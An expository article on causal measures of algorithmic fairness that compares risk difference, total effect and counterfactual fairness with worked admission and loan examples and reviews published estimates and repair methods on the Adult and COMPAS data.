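Comparing men and women within each department can also mislead auditors. Salimi and colleagues illustrate this with a second college, but the admission rates in their text don't match those in their table, so the following version uses new numbers.

Half of the applicants of each sex are qualified, and both departments admit exactly the qualified ones. Qualified women and unqualified men apply to department A with probability 0.8. Unqualified women and qualified men apply there with probability 0.2. With 100 applicants of each sex, the results are as follows.

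| Admitted | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Department B | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Whole college | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Department A seems to discriminate heavily against men and department B against women. But no directed path leads from sex to admission, so the college is justifiably fair whichever variables are admissible. The gaps arise because sex and qualification both influence where people apply, which makes department a collider:

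S → department ← qualification → Ŷ.

An auditor can find K-fairness here by adjusting for qualification. If everybody had to apply to department A, half of the men and half of the women would get in.

A fair college could produce the same table as the discriminating one. Suppose that, among 100 applicants of each sex, 16 are qualified for department A, 16 for department B and 68 for neither. All qualified applicants apply to the department they are qualified for and are admitted. Of the 68 unqualified men, 4 apply to A and 64 to B, while 64 of the unqualified women apply to A and 4 to B. The admission figures would match those of the discriminating college, so an auditor who doesn't know applicants' qualifications could not tell the two apart. The inequalities from the Berkeley analysis wouldn't help either, since the largest sum in this table is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, which is below 1.

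### When S decides every case

Discrimination can be even harder to see if the variable that would reveal it is missing from the records. Suppose a college tosses a coin to assign each application to one of two officers. Officer 1 admits every man and no women, while officer 0 admits every woman and no men. If u is the officer's number and f(s, u) is the decision,

f(s, 1) = s and f(s, 0) = 1 − s.

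Half of the men and half of the women get in, so the risk difference and the total effect are both zero. But every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different.

Salimi and colleagues use a rule of this form to show the limits of their definitions. If the records contain only sex and the decision, there is no other variable to fix, so the college satisfies even the strictest version of interventional fairness. If the records also include the officer, the admission rate with u fixed at 1 is 100% for men and zero for women.

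The rule violates faithfulness because sex influences the decision but is unrelated to it in the data. Bhadane and colleagues use a similar rule to show that equal admission rates within every department would not prove that sex has no direct influence on admission, even if department and admission had no hidden common cause.

Exact cancellation is unlikely unless someone arranges it, but a college that must equalise its overall admission rates has a reason to do so, and it can do so without treating individuals fairly. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a university that satisfies demographic parity by admitting women who have faced few barriers but not those who have faced many.

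### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva introduced in 2017, is an attempt to define fairness for individuals. It asks whether a person with recorded characteristics x and group s would have had the same chance of approval in the other group:

P(Ŷ_{S←0} = 1 | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_{S←1} = 1 | X = x, S = s).

Here Ŷ_{S←1} is the decision that the person would have received if S had been 1. To calculate it, the analyst first uses x and s to infer the person's background variables U, which are the unrecorded causes of the recorded characteristics. The analyst then sets S to 1 and recalculates everything that S affects, including the decision.

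Counterfactual fairness requires knowing how a particular person would change, whereas the total effect only compares averages over a population. The blind version of the bank's classifier approves 40% of group 1 members from region 1 who have short credit histories. In group 0, 60% of people have long histories, compared with 40% in group 1. If belonging to group 0 never shortened anyone's history, a third of the group 1 members with short histories would have had long ones in group 0, and their approval rate there would be about 57%. If the histories a person would have in the two groups were unrelated, 60% would have had long ones, and the rate would be 70%.

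Both assumptions fit the bank's records and give the same total effect of −0.10. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random couldn't show which is right, because each person would be in only one group. Loftus and colleagues point out more generally that two models can give the same predictions for every intervention but different predictions for counterfactuals.

Despite its purpose, counterfactual fairness can miss discrimination against individuals. If the records omit the officer, each applicant at the coin-tossing college has the same 50% chance of admission as a man or as a woman, so the college is counterfactually fair. Salimi and colleagues report that the researchers who proposed the definition confirmed this. The college fails a stricter version proposed by Bhadane and colleagues, which requires the decision itself to stay the same with probability 1.

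### Is counterfactual fairness the same as demographic parity?

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva, who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that the equivalence is false. The equivalence claim still circulates, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats it as an established result.

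#### From counterfactual fairness to demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter assume that the background variables U are independent of S. Their proof starts from the definition and averages it over the characteristics x of everyone in group s:

P(Ŷ_{S←0} = 1 | S = s) = P(Ŷ_{S←1} = 1 | S = s).

If U is independent of S, knowing that somebody belongs to group s says nothing about their background variables. The condition S = s can therefore go, which leaves

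P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 0)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 1)).

This means the total effect is zero. Independence also means that S and the decision have no common cause, so the risk difference equals the total effect. The risk difference is therefore also zero, which is demographic parity.

Silva accepts this direction for graphs in which U is independent of S and the predictor uses only U. Bhadane and colleagues prove that it also holds for Berkeley, even if department and admission have a hidden common cause, because nothing causes sex. The 9.7-point gap therefore shows that Berkeley's admissions were not counterfactually fair, at least if selection played no role.

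The argument fails if S has a cause that also influences the decision. Suppose the bank in the loan example approved everyone from region 1 and nobody from region 0. Changing people's religion would not change where they grew up, so every decision would stay the same and the bank would be counterfactually fair. But it would approve 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0.

Rosenblatt and Witter defend their assumption by saying that no causal model they know of has an arrow into the protected attribute. Silva answers that researchers use simple graphs when introducing a new idea so that readers focus on it. This is convincing, since religion and disability plainly have causes. Silva adds that path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple link to demographic parity. For example, if the path through department is considered fair, a university can pass such a test despite a large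 gap in its admission rates.

#### From demographic parity to counterfactual fairness

Rosenblatt and Witter prove the other direction by taking any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and calling its output the person's background variable u. They then define a new predictor that returns u. Since the first predictor satisfies demographic parity, u is independent of S, as a background variable should be. The new predictor ignores S, so changing S while keeping u fixed never changes its output.

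The discriminating college is a counterexample. It admits 32% of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity. But its departments decide by hobbies that reveal sex, and department A would have admitted many of the women it rejected if they had been men. Applying the proof here means labeling each applicant's admission decision a background variable and concluding that it would have been the same if the applicant had been of the other sex. That conclusion is false, because the label doesn't change how the departments decide.

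Silva describes the same error in general terms. A background variable in a causal model is supposed to cause the recorded characteristics, and a quantity calculated from those characteristics is not one of their causes.

Part of the disagreement is about what the theorem claims. Rosenblatt and Witter say they consider a setting in which nobody has specified a causal model, so they can choose one. Their proof shows that some model makes the predictor look fair, but an auditor needs to know whether it is fair under the model that describes the world. Silva points out that an adversary could equally choose a model that fits the data and makes the same predictor unfair. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, builds on this kind of dependence on the causal model, studying observers with different models who reach different verdicts on the same criterion.

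#### Silva's counterexample

Silva also gives a counterexample that doesn't depend on an odd choice of background variable. Suppose that X is a test score with a normal distribution in each group, that nothing confounds S and X, and that the predictor measures how far people are above or below their own group's average:

Ŷ = (X − μ_S) / σ_S.

Here μ_S and σ_S are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the person's group. Ŷ has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity.

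Whether the predictor is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores the same person would have in the two groups. Someone with Ŷ = z in their own group would have a Ŷ with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ² in the other group. If ρ = 1, Ŷ stays at z and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average in their own group (Ŷ = 2) would have a mean Ŷ of only 1 in the other. With an admission cut-off of 1, that person gets in but would have had only a 50% chance in the other group.

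The data can't identify ρ, since nobody has a score in both groups. Many applied models implicitly set it to 1. The equation X = S + ε, for example, gives each person a single error term ε that stays the same whatever S is. Demographic parity can then lead to counterfactual fairness, but only because the equation already assumes how each person's X would change with S.

This matters for Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments, which compared three algorithms from the 2017 paper with two simple benchmarks. One benchmark is essentially Silva's predictor, rescaled to the distribution of the whole population. The other takes each person's rank within their own group and assigns them the value at that rank in the whole population. On law school data, both benchmarks produced nearly identical distributions of predictions across the groups, with errors of about 0.92. The algorithm that predicts from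 an inferred background variable also achieved parity, but with a larger error of 0.936. Another of the three had a smaller error than both benchmarks, 0.908, but its predictions differed between the groups.

Rosenblatt and Witter take this as evidence that the benchmarks are better at achieving counterfactual fairness. The experiments show that the benchmarks easily achieve demographic parity, but they can't show that the benchmarks are counterfactually fair, because that would require knowing whether people would keep the same rank in another group. Silva also objects that one of the three algorithms differs from the original method, which uses only variables that S does not affect. Rosenblatt and Witter's version uses every variable except the protected attributes.

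#### Would people keep their rank?

An example from Fawkes and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that people would keep their rank if S were different. Suppose S is a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who still applies to law school, with grades that are average among applicants with the disability, is probably exceptional and might have been among the best applicants if they didn't have it. A model that preserves ranks would treat them as an average applicant without the disability, which Fawkes and colleagues consider unfair.

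Silva replies that counterfactual fairness can reward such a candidate. If two candidates have the same score, only the first has the disability, and the disability never raises anyone's score, then the first would have scored at least as well without the disability and the second would have scored no better with it. A predictor that gives positive weight to both of a person's possible scores will therefore rank the first candidate at least as high as the second. This answers the charge that the definition must ignore the candidate's achievement, but how far ahead the candidate should be still depends on the model of how the disability affects scores.

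#### A conditional version of the equivalence

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people who share the same value of an additional variable V, which the method calculates from their characteristics and their group. Parity among these people is a much stronger requirement than equal rates overall. The equivalence holds only under the paper's causal model.

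That model also assumes that chance events, such as having a noisy neighbour who distracts a pupil from homework, are drawn again when estimating how the pupil would have done in another group. This assumption can determine whether treatment counts as unequal. At the coin-tossing college, an applicant whose sex was changed would still have a 50% chance of admission if the coin were tossed again, but would be certain to get the opposite decision if the officer stayed the same.

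## What the two measures show on real datasets

Studies that estimate these measures on real data mostly reuse a few public datasets, such as the Adult census data and the COMPAS data on defendants in Broward County. In most of them, the outcome is a person's actual income or reoffending, not a classifier's decision. The formulas stay the same, with the recorded outcome Y in place of Ŷ, but the results describe the labour market or the justice system. A classifier trained on these records may widen or narrow the gaps. Researchers also don't know the formula that produced people's incomes, as they could when auditing a classifier.

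### Sex and income in the Adult data

Adult has a training file with 32,561 people and a test file with 16,281. In the training file, 30.6% of the men and 10.9% of the women earned more than $50,000 a year. With men as group 1, the risk difference is 0.196.

In *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) estimated that the total effect of sex on income is 0.1936. They reduced every variable to two values and estimated a causal graph from the data. They report 65,123 records, the total you get by counting the test file twice. With that count, 13,174 of 43,510 men and 2,359 of 21,613 women had high incomes, so the risk difference is also 0.1936.

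If nothing in Xu and colleagues' graph causes sex, the total effect equals the risk difference, so we would expect an exact match. The other arrows determine how the effect divides among the paths, but they can't change its total. For example, Xu and colleagues found that paths through marital status account for 0.1754 of the 0.1936. Reducing education or working hours to two values doesn't change the total either, because sex and income already had only two values. The published total effect is therefore the risk difference, interpreted as causal by assuming that nothing confounds sex and income.

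*Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* gives 0.1854 for the same effect, using a graph from earlier literature and neural networks trained to imitate the mechanisms in it. The reported spread of the estimate is 0.0301, so the difference from the raw gap is well within the noise. Imitation alone can shift the figure by this much. Xu and colleagues found a total effect of 0.1721 on artificial data from a model that imitates Adult.

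The same article puts the total effect of race in the COMPAS data at 0.2389, using 6,172 defendants. This figure is harder to match. In the standard file of that size, about 52% of African Americans and 38% of everyone else reoffended within two years, a risk difference of 0.14. If race has no causes in the graph, its total effect on reoffending should also be 0.14. The racial gap in high COMPAS scores is about 0.25, so 0.2389 would make more sense as an effect on scores. But the article's classifiers were right only about 65% of the time, which is typical of predicting reoffending.

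### Letting an algorithm draw the graph

Researchers without a causal graph can use a causal discovery algorithm to search the data for one. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) ran several of these algorithms on the same datasets and compared the resulting effects. A longer version with the same title (Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2022) explains how the algorithms work.

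- PC starts with a line between every two variables. It removes a line if the two variables are unrelated, either overall or among records that share the values of some other variables. It then looks for colliders, which it can recognise because two unrelated causes become related once one conditions on their common effect. This gives some lines a direction, and further directions follow from those.
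- FCI works in a similar way but allows for unrecorded common causes.
- GES adds and removes arrows to improve a score that rewards fitting the data and penalises complexity.
- SBCN, a method for studying discrimination, draws arrows from earlier events to later ones that they make more probable.

Data alone often can't determine which way an arrow points, as in the earlier coin example. Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues tested the algorithms on 100,000 simulated records from a graph with seven arrows. PC, FCI and GES each found the right direction for four arrows and left the other three undirected, and more data would not have revealed their directions. LiNGAM, another algorithm they tested, assumes linear relationships and noise that isn't normally distributed. It found all seven arrows when those assumptions held but failed when the noise was normal. The researchers didn't run LiNGAM on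 COMPAS or Adult, which mix numbers and categories.

For the real datasets, they gave the algorithms only information about which variables come earlier in time. If some lines remained undirected, they calculated the effects for every permissible combination of directions. The COMPAS rows below show the effect of race on recorded reoffending, and the Adult rows show the effect of sex on recorded income.

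| Dataset and algorithm | Causes of S in the graph | Risk difference | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, PC or GES | None | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| COMPAS, FCI | Age and sex | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| Adult, GES | None | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| Adult, GES | Age | 0.196 | 0.157 |

In the rows where S has no causes, age is a mediator. Neither version is believable, because age doesn't affect a person's sex or race and isn't affected by them. The association between sex and age in Adult probably comes from selection. The dataset includes only people who worked, and the women in it are on average about two and a half years younger than the men. If sex and age both affect who works, restricting the data to workers opens a path between them, and adjusting for age blocks it. So 0.157 is easier to defend than 0.196, even though the arrow from age to sex is wrong. The 0.157 estimate would still be biased if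 employment also depended on something unrecorded that affects income, such as health.

The effects along particular paths are even less stable. In the COMPAS data, the part of the effect that runs through age and sex is 0.096 if both are mediators. Reversing one arrow, so that age becomes a confounder, changes it to −0.064. The algorithms also differ in whether they draw a direct arrow from race to reoffending; PC and FCI do, while GES and SBCN do not. Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues consider this difference crucial because they treat every direct effect as discriminatory. That rule makes sense when the outcome is a decision, but reoffending is not a decision, and a direct arrow here could represent heavier policing of one group or a mediator that nobody recorded.

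### How far the published effects differ

On Adult, estimates of the total effect of sex range from half a percentage point to nearly 20 points, although the raw gap hardly changes from study to study. The lowest estimate comes from an automated report by Berarducci and colleagues that treated family relationship as a confounder. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025), which also uses Adult and considers age, sex and race as sensitive attributes, reports an even wider range. The total effect is 0.3861 with a graph from PC, which contains 32 indirect paths, 0.2142 with a graph from GES, and 0.0077 with the paper's own method, which uses a language model to help draw the graph.

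One way to choose between causal graphs is to test how well they reproduce the data. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) did this for several datasets and found that the best algorithm for learning the graph varied. On Adult, PC's graphs succeeded 40% of the time, well below GES's. GES also did best on a dataset of bank customers but worst on one of students. However, a good fit is weak evidence that a graph gives the right total effect, because two graphs can fit equally well even when a variable is a confounder in one and a mediator in the other.

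A stricter test compares a learned graph with one that researchers already trust. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) runs this test on heart failure data, using a benchmark graph with 27 links. PC and FCI each recovered seven links and added four false ones. GES recovered six and added one false link, and a version of LiNGAM recovered ten and added three. In FCI's graph, only one mediator remained, and the estimated spurious effect differed from the estimate under the benchmark graph.

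Because learned graphs miss so many links, the absence of a path from the attribute is weak evidence that the attribute has no effect. *Causal Humility* proposes that auditors report separately whether a path from the attribute to the outcome is visible, absent or unresolved. The paper applied PC, FCI and GES to Adult, and FCI left many of the relevant links unresolved. An auditor who counted those links as absent would conclude that the data showed no effect, when FCI had only failed to determine the links' direction.

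### Benchmark experiments on confounders and colliders

In *Dissecting Causal Biases*, Binkytė and colleagues used graphs from these algorithms to measure how much the biases they study matter in practice. They used PC's graph for COMPAS, GES's for a Dutch census that records the sex and occupation of 60,420 people, and LiNGAM's for Communities and Crime. Each of the 1,994 records in Communities and Crime describes a US community, so "race" means the community's racial make-up and the outcome is its rate of violent crime.

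Adjusting for one confounder at a time changed the gaps little, but adjusting for all of them together had a larger effect and could remove the Dutch gap between men and women entirely. If this result is correct, the Dutch census has a clear risk difference but a total effect of about zero.

I would be wrong to read much into this without looking at the graph.

Besides sex and occupation, the variables are age, employment, education and marital status, none of which causes a person's sex. Education and employment are much more likely to be mediators, in which case adjusting for them hides part of the effect of sex on occupation. Binkytė and colleagues offer the experiments as illustrations and don't claim that their graphs are correct.

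Conditioning on colliders distorted the estimated disparity more, and could reverse its apparent direction so that the privileged group seemed to suffer the discrimination. This happened with age in COMPAS, economic status in the Dutch census, and poverty, unemployment or divorce in Communities and Crime. But poverty is a collider only if violent crime makes a community poorer. If poverty instead leads to crime, it is either a mediator, in which case conditioning on it removes part of the effect, or a confounder, in which case conditioning on it corrects a bias. The graph for COMPAS also presents age as a possible confounder. The experiments reliably show that adjustment can change the estimate substantially, but whether the change is a bias depends on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph.

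### Bounds for effects that the data cannot determine

When an effect is not identifiable, the data can still limit it. Consider again the auditor whose list shows only religion and the bank's decision, with 500 applicants in each group and approval rates of 0.52 and 0.38. Under do(S = 1), the members of group 1 would get the same decisions as before, which gives approvals for 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26 of all applicants. The decisions for the other half could be anything, so they add between 0 and 0.50. The same reasoning applies to do(S = 0):

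0.26 ≤ P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 1)) ≤ 0.76

0.19 ≤ P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 0)) ≤ 0.69

The total effect is therefore between 0.26 − 0.69 = −0.43 and 0.76 − 0.19 = +0.57. This interval contains both −0.10 and +0.14, the effects in the two populations that could have produced the list. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, an interval of this kind always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so it can never show whether the effect is positive or negative. Narrower bounds require further assumptions, such as the absence of some arrows from the causal graph.

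*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* uses simulation to calculate narrower intervals for COMPAS. Simulation is difficult because an unrecorded cause could take any values. The paper proves that a variable with a limited number of values can replace that cause without changing the answer, and that 17 values are enough with four yes-or-no variables. The algorithm draws thousands of causal models that fit both the graph and the data, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. On simulated data, where the true values were known, the intervals contained them.

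The outcome in these results is a COMPAS score above 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is unfavourable. Unlike most outcomes in this section, it is the output of a program. The researchers reduced all variables to two values and compared African Americans with everyone else, people over 30 with younger people, and men with women. They used the FCI algorithm to produce the graph and completed it with background knowledge. The table shows how much each part contributes to the observed gap. The sign of the direct part is reversed from the published version so that the parts add up.

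| Attribute | Observed gap | Direct part | Indirect part | Spurious part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.254 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 |
| Age | −0.202 | −0.451 to −0.033 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 |
| Sex | 0.063 | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 |

For race, the risk difference is 25 percentage points, and the total effect is zero by assumption, because the graph has no directed path from race to the score. The spurious part therefore has to equal the whole gap, and the narrow interval around 0.254 reflects only noise. The graph is doubtful because it implies that race has no influence on a defendant's criminal record, while the article's introductory example includes such an influence, through judges who treat the same conduct more strictly. If race does influence the record, part of the 25 points is an indirect effect.

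The intervals for age and sex show more clearly what the data leave open. For sex, both the indirect and the spurious part could be positive or negative. For age, the direct part suggests that being over 30 lowers the chance of a high score, but that estimate applies only to people who are over 30. The corresponding interval for the whole population runs from −0.004 to +0.098, mostly in the opposite direction. Unlike the bounds in the bank example, these intervals are not guaranteed. They leave out 5% of the sampled models, and the algorithm's starting assumptions about the unrecorded causes partly determine which models it samples.

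### ADHD and school grades

Bounds allow for any unrecorded confounder that fits the graph. A sensitivity analysis instead calculates how strong such a confounder would have to be to overturn a particular estimate. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (Ai, 2026) combines a sensitivity analysis with a decomposition of the gap in grades between US students with and without a diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The outcome is again a recorded one, the grade average in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), measured in standard deviations.

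The data cover 14,600 students, of whom 1,570 had a diagnosis. Ai used the standard fairness model. The confounders are race, sex, family background, science identity (how far students see themselves as science people) and educational expectations. The last two come from a ninth-grade survey. The mediators are mathematics courses and science club membership in later years.

| Part of the gap in STEM grades | Standard deviations |
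|---|---|
| Spurious | −0.144 |
| Indirect | −0.102 |
| Direct | −0.424 |
| Observed gap | −0.670 |

A separate estimate of the total effect, averaged over all students, is −0.530 (95% confidence interval −0.59 to −0.47). Subtracting it from the observed gap leaves −0.140, so the two definitions of the spurious effect nearly agree here. About a fifth of the gap is spurious, partly because boys are more likely to have a diagnosis and tend to get lower grades. For science identity in eleventh grade, the observed gap is only −0.068, and the total effect of −0.026 is consistent with zero.

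According to the sensitivity analysis, an unrecorded confounder would have to explain at least 14.2% of the remaining variation in both diagnosis and grades to reduce the effect on grades to zero. Among the recorded confounders, sex has the strongest link to diagnosis and explains 1.7% of its variation, while family background has the strongest link to grades and explains 7.8%. To check positivity, Ai also removed students whose characteristics made a diagnosis extremely likely or unlikely, and the parts of the gap changed by less than 0.05.

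These checks make it unlikely that a missing confounder explains the whole effect, but they don't test whether the recorded variables are assigned the right causal roles. Many children are diagnosed well before ninth grade. By then, ADHD may already have lowered their expectations of going to university, which would make expectations a mediator. Adjusting for expectations would then misclassify part of ADHD's effect as spurious, and the true total effect would probably be larger than 0.53 standard deviations.

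## Training a classifier to satisfy each criterion

Developers who train a classifier to close a gap between groups must first decide which gap to close, because a correction that removes the total effect can widen the risk difference, and vice versa.

### Correcting the bank's classifier

In the loan example, the risk difference is +0.14 and the total effect is −0.10. The bank could remove the total effect by approving 65% of applicants from region 1 and 25% of those from region 0, regardless of religion. It would still make 450 loans, but the risk difference would grow to +0.24. This is because the penalty on group 1 had been offsetting part of its regional advantage.

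If the bank instead wanted demographic parity, it could cut group 1's approval rate by 14 points in each region, to 46% and 6%. Both groups would then have an overall rate of 38%, but the total effect would move from −0.10 to −0.24. Raising group 0's rates by 14 points would also move the total effect to −0.24, but the bank would make 520 loans instead of 380.

| Classifier | Group 1, by region (1, 0) | Group 0, by region (1, 0) | Risk difference | Total effect |
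|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.30 | +0.14 | −0.10 |
| Same rates within each region | 0.65, 0.25 | 0.65, 0.25 | +0.24 | 0 |
| Stricter with group 1 | 0.46, 0.06 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Same rate for everyone | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, coming from region 1 raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points. This keeps the two measures 0.24 apart, so at least one must have an absolute value of 0.12 or more. To bring both to zero, the bank has to stop favouring region 1, which means more bad loans if region predicts repayment.

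The measures don't always conflict. If the two groups swapped regional mixes, the risk difference would be −0.34, and removing the total effect would shrink it to −0.24.

Removing the total effect can also require the bank to consider applicants' religion. The blind version of its classifier disadvantages group 1 only through credit history. To approve 65% of both groups in region 1, the bank would have to ignore credit history or be more lenient with members of group 1 who have short histories.

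### A penalty during training

A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors on the training records. Zuo and colleagues add a penalty for unfairness, so that training minimises

average prediction error + λ × |P(ŷ | do(S = 1)) − P(ŷ | do(S = 0))|.

The parameter λ sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. If there are admissible variables, the intervention fixes them too. With S = s in place of do(S = s), the penalty would be on the risk difference.

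Nobody has records from a world in which everybody belongs to the same group, so the method simulates them:

1. A causal discovery algorithm draws a graph of the inputs, and the researchers add what they know, for example that age comes before everything else. Some lines may remain undirected.
2. The researchers add the prediction to the graph, with an arrow from every input. They prove that this doesn't disturb the rest of the graph.
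3. They fit a statistical model for each variable given its direct causes. Variables that undirected lines connect form a block, which gets a single model.
4. They set S to 0 for everyone and generate the other variables in causal order, then do the same with S set to 1.
5. A neural network trains on the real records for accuracy and on the two simulated populations for the penalty.

An undirected line between wages and savings, for example, is not a problem, because the model treats the two as a block. The total effect can be computed from the graph unless an undirected line touches S. When one does, Zuo and colleagues consider every permissible direction and average the penalties. But a small average can hide a large effect in one graph. One of their test cases allowed nine graphs, so an average gap of 2 points could mean a gap of 18 points in one graph and none in the others.

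The researchers tested the method on simulated data from random graphs with 5 to 30 variables, using ten graphs of each size and 1,000 records per graph. A model that used only variables S could not affect was almost perfectly fair but predicted much worse than one that used all the variables. For some values of λ, the penalised model was almost as fair as the first and almost as accurate as the second. The results were similar when they learned the graph from the data instead of using the true one.

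They also ran it on the mathematics grades of 395 students, with sex as the protected attribute, and on 4,539 borrowers aged 23 or 30, with age as the protected attribute. Higher values of λ again reduced unfairness but also lowered accuracy somewhat. But for both datasets the researchers assumed a graph in which the protected attribute has no causes, and they measured the remaining effect by comparing the two groups in the test data. The risk difference and the total effect are therefore equal, so these tests can't show whether a causal penalty achieves anything that a demographic parity penalty would not. The student test set also had only 39 people.

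### Repairing the training data

Salimi and colleagues' system, Capuchin, changes the training records but not the learning algorithm. The user supplies a list of admissible variables instead of a causal graph. Capuchin adds and removes records until, among people with the same values of the admissible variables, the recorded outcome is unrelated to the protected attribute and to every inadmissible variable. Salimi and colleagues prove that a classifier that closely reproduces the outcomes in the repaired data is justifiably fair.

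The loan table can illustrate independent coupling, the simplest of their repair methods. Suppose region is admissible and the only other variable is religion. In region 1, the bank approved 310 of 500 applicants, or 62%, so the repaired data give both groups that rate, with approvals for 248 of the 400 members of group 1 and 62 of the 100 members of group 0. In region 0, the bank approved 140 of 500, or 28%, so the repaired data have approvals for 28 of the 100 members of group 1 and 112 of the 400 members of group 0. The repair amounts to changing 32 of the 1,000 decisions. A classifier that learned these rates would have a total effect of zero and a risk difference of 0.204, again larger than the original 0.14.

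The list of admissible variables determines which measure the repair corrects. If region were also inadmissible, everyone would get the overall rate of 45%, and both measures would be zero. If both credit history and region were admissible, the blind classifier's decisions would need no repair, and the total effect would stay at −0.10.

A second method uses matrix factorisation to find a nearby table in which the groups have proportional counts. A third uses a logic solver to look for the smallest set of records to add or delete. Finding the smallest repair is computationally hard in general, but the solver can also remove only some of the violations. On the Adult data, the repairs took 12 to 40 seconds.

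For that test, Salimi and colleagues treated occupation, education, working hours and age as admissible, and marital status as inadmissible. They trained three kinds of classifier on the repaired data and tested them on unrepaired records. They measured bias as an odds ratio comparing women and men who are alike in the admissible variables. The partial repair removed almost half the bias and lowered accuracy by only 1%. The total effect of sex would also include its influence on occupation and education, which this repair deliberately leaves in place.

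They also compared Capuchin with two earlier methods that aim for demographic parity. On a simplified version of Adult, all the methods reduced the odds-ratio bias. On a simplified version of COMPAS, the two parity methods brought the groups' average predictions closer together but increased the disparity between the groups among people with similar criminal records, this time to the disadvantage of the majority group. Some of these increases were too small to rule out chance. Still, the COMPAS results show the same kind of conflict in real data as the bank's third row, although the odds ratio is not a total effect.

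### Generating artificial data

A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks trained against each other. A generator produces artificial records, and a discriminator classifies records as real or artificial. As both improve, the artificial records come to resemble the real data. FairGAN (2018) adds a second discriminator that enforces demographic parity.

CFGAN, the method in *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks*, uses two generators and two discriminators. Each generator contains one small network per variable, and these networks are connected according to the arrows of a causal graph. The first generator imitates the observed data. The second is a copy that omits the arrows into S and fixes S at 0 or 1, which produces the two populations under intervention. The generators share their parameters and random inputs.

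One discriminator compares the first generator's records with real ones. The other distinguishes the second generator's decisions under do(S = 1) from those under do(S = 0). Once it does no better than chance, the total effect in the second generator is zero. Because the generators share their parameters, the first generator's records then also come from a model with no total effect. Developers can use those records to train any classifier.

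Xu and colleagues tested CFGAN on their two-valued version of the Adult data. The χ² distance in the table measures how far the artificial data are from the real data. The last column gives the range of accuracy across four types of classifier trained on each dataset. CausalGAN imitates the real data with no fairness requirement.

| Training data | Total effect of sex | χ² distance | Classifier accuracy |
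|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.1936 | 0 | 81.7–81.8% |
| CausalGAN | 0.1721 | 14,482 | 81.4–81.6% |
| FairGAN | 0.0021 | 41,931 | 80.8–81.4% |
| CFGAN | 0.0102 | 14,566 | 81.2–81.3% |

FairGAN left a smaller effect than CFGAN, but its data were almost three times as far from the real data. CFGAN's data were barely farther from the real data than CausalGAN's, so nearly all of that distance came from imperfect imitation rather than the fairness requirement. The choice between FairGAN and CFGAN changed classifier accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

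Xu and colleagues suggest that FairGAN removes too much information because it ignores causes. That is plausible, since FairGAN removes the association between sex and every other variable, while CFGAN only has to equalise income. But confounding can't explain the difference if nothing in the graph causes sex. A better test of the causal approach would use an attribute with known causes, such as religion in the loan example.

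CFGAN can also target particular paths by letting the second generator pass on a change in S only along those paths. This reduced the effect through marital status from 0.1754 to 0.0030, with a larger χ² distance of 19,724. These and Capuchin's are early results, from 2019, on small tabular datasets.

### The cost in accuracy

In Xu and colleagues' version of Adult, 76.15% of people had low incomes, so predicting a low income for everybody would be right that often. Classifiers trained on the real data were right about 81.8% of the time, less than six points more. One of the comparison methods, a counterfactually fair classifier that uses only variables sex does not affect, was right 76.15% of the time and its measured effects were all exactly zero, so it almost certainly predicted a low income for everybody.

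Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, split the cost of fairness by causal path. In their introductory example, S is 0 for half of the population and 1 for the other half, and affects a mediator W and an outcome Y:

W = βS + noise  Y = αS + γW + noise.

The best predictor is αS + γW. Removing the direct effect leaves γW, which raises the average squared error by α²/2. Removing the indirect effect as well means dropping W altogether, which adds another β²γ²/2 + αβγ + γ²σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in W. (The published formula has only half of the αβγ term.)

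With all of these quantities equal to 1, the costs are as follows. The last row is an addition to the published example.

| Predictor | What it removes | Gap between groups | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| S + W | Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| W | Direct effect | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Direct and indirect effects | 0 | 3 |
| W − S | Total effect only | 0 | 2 |

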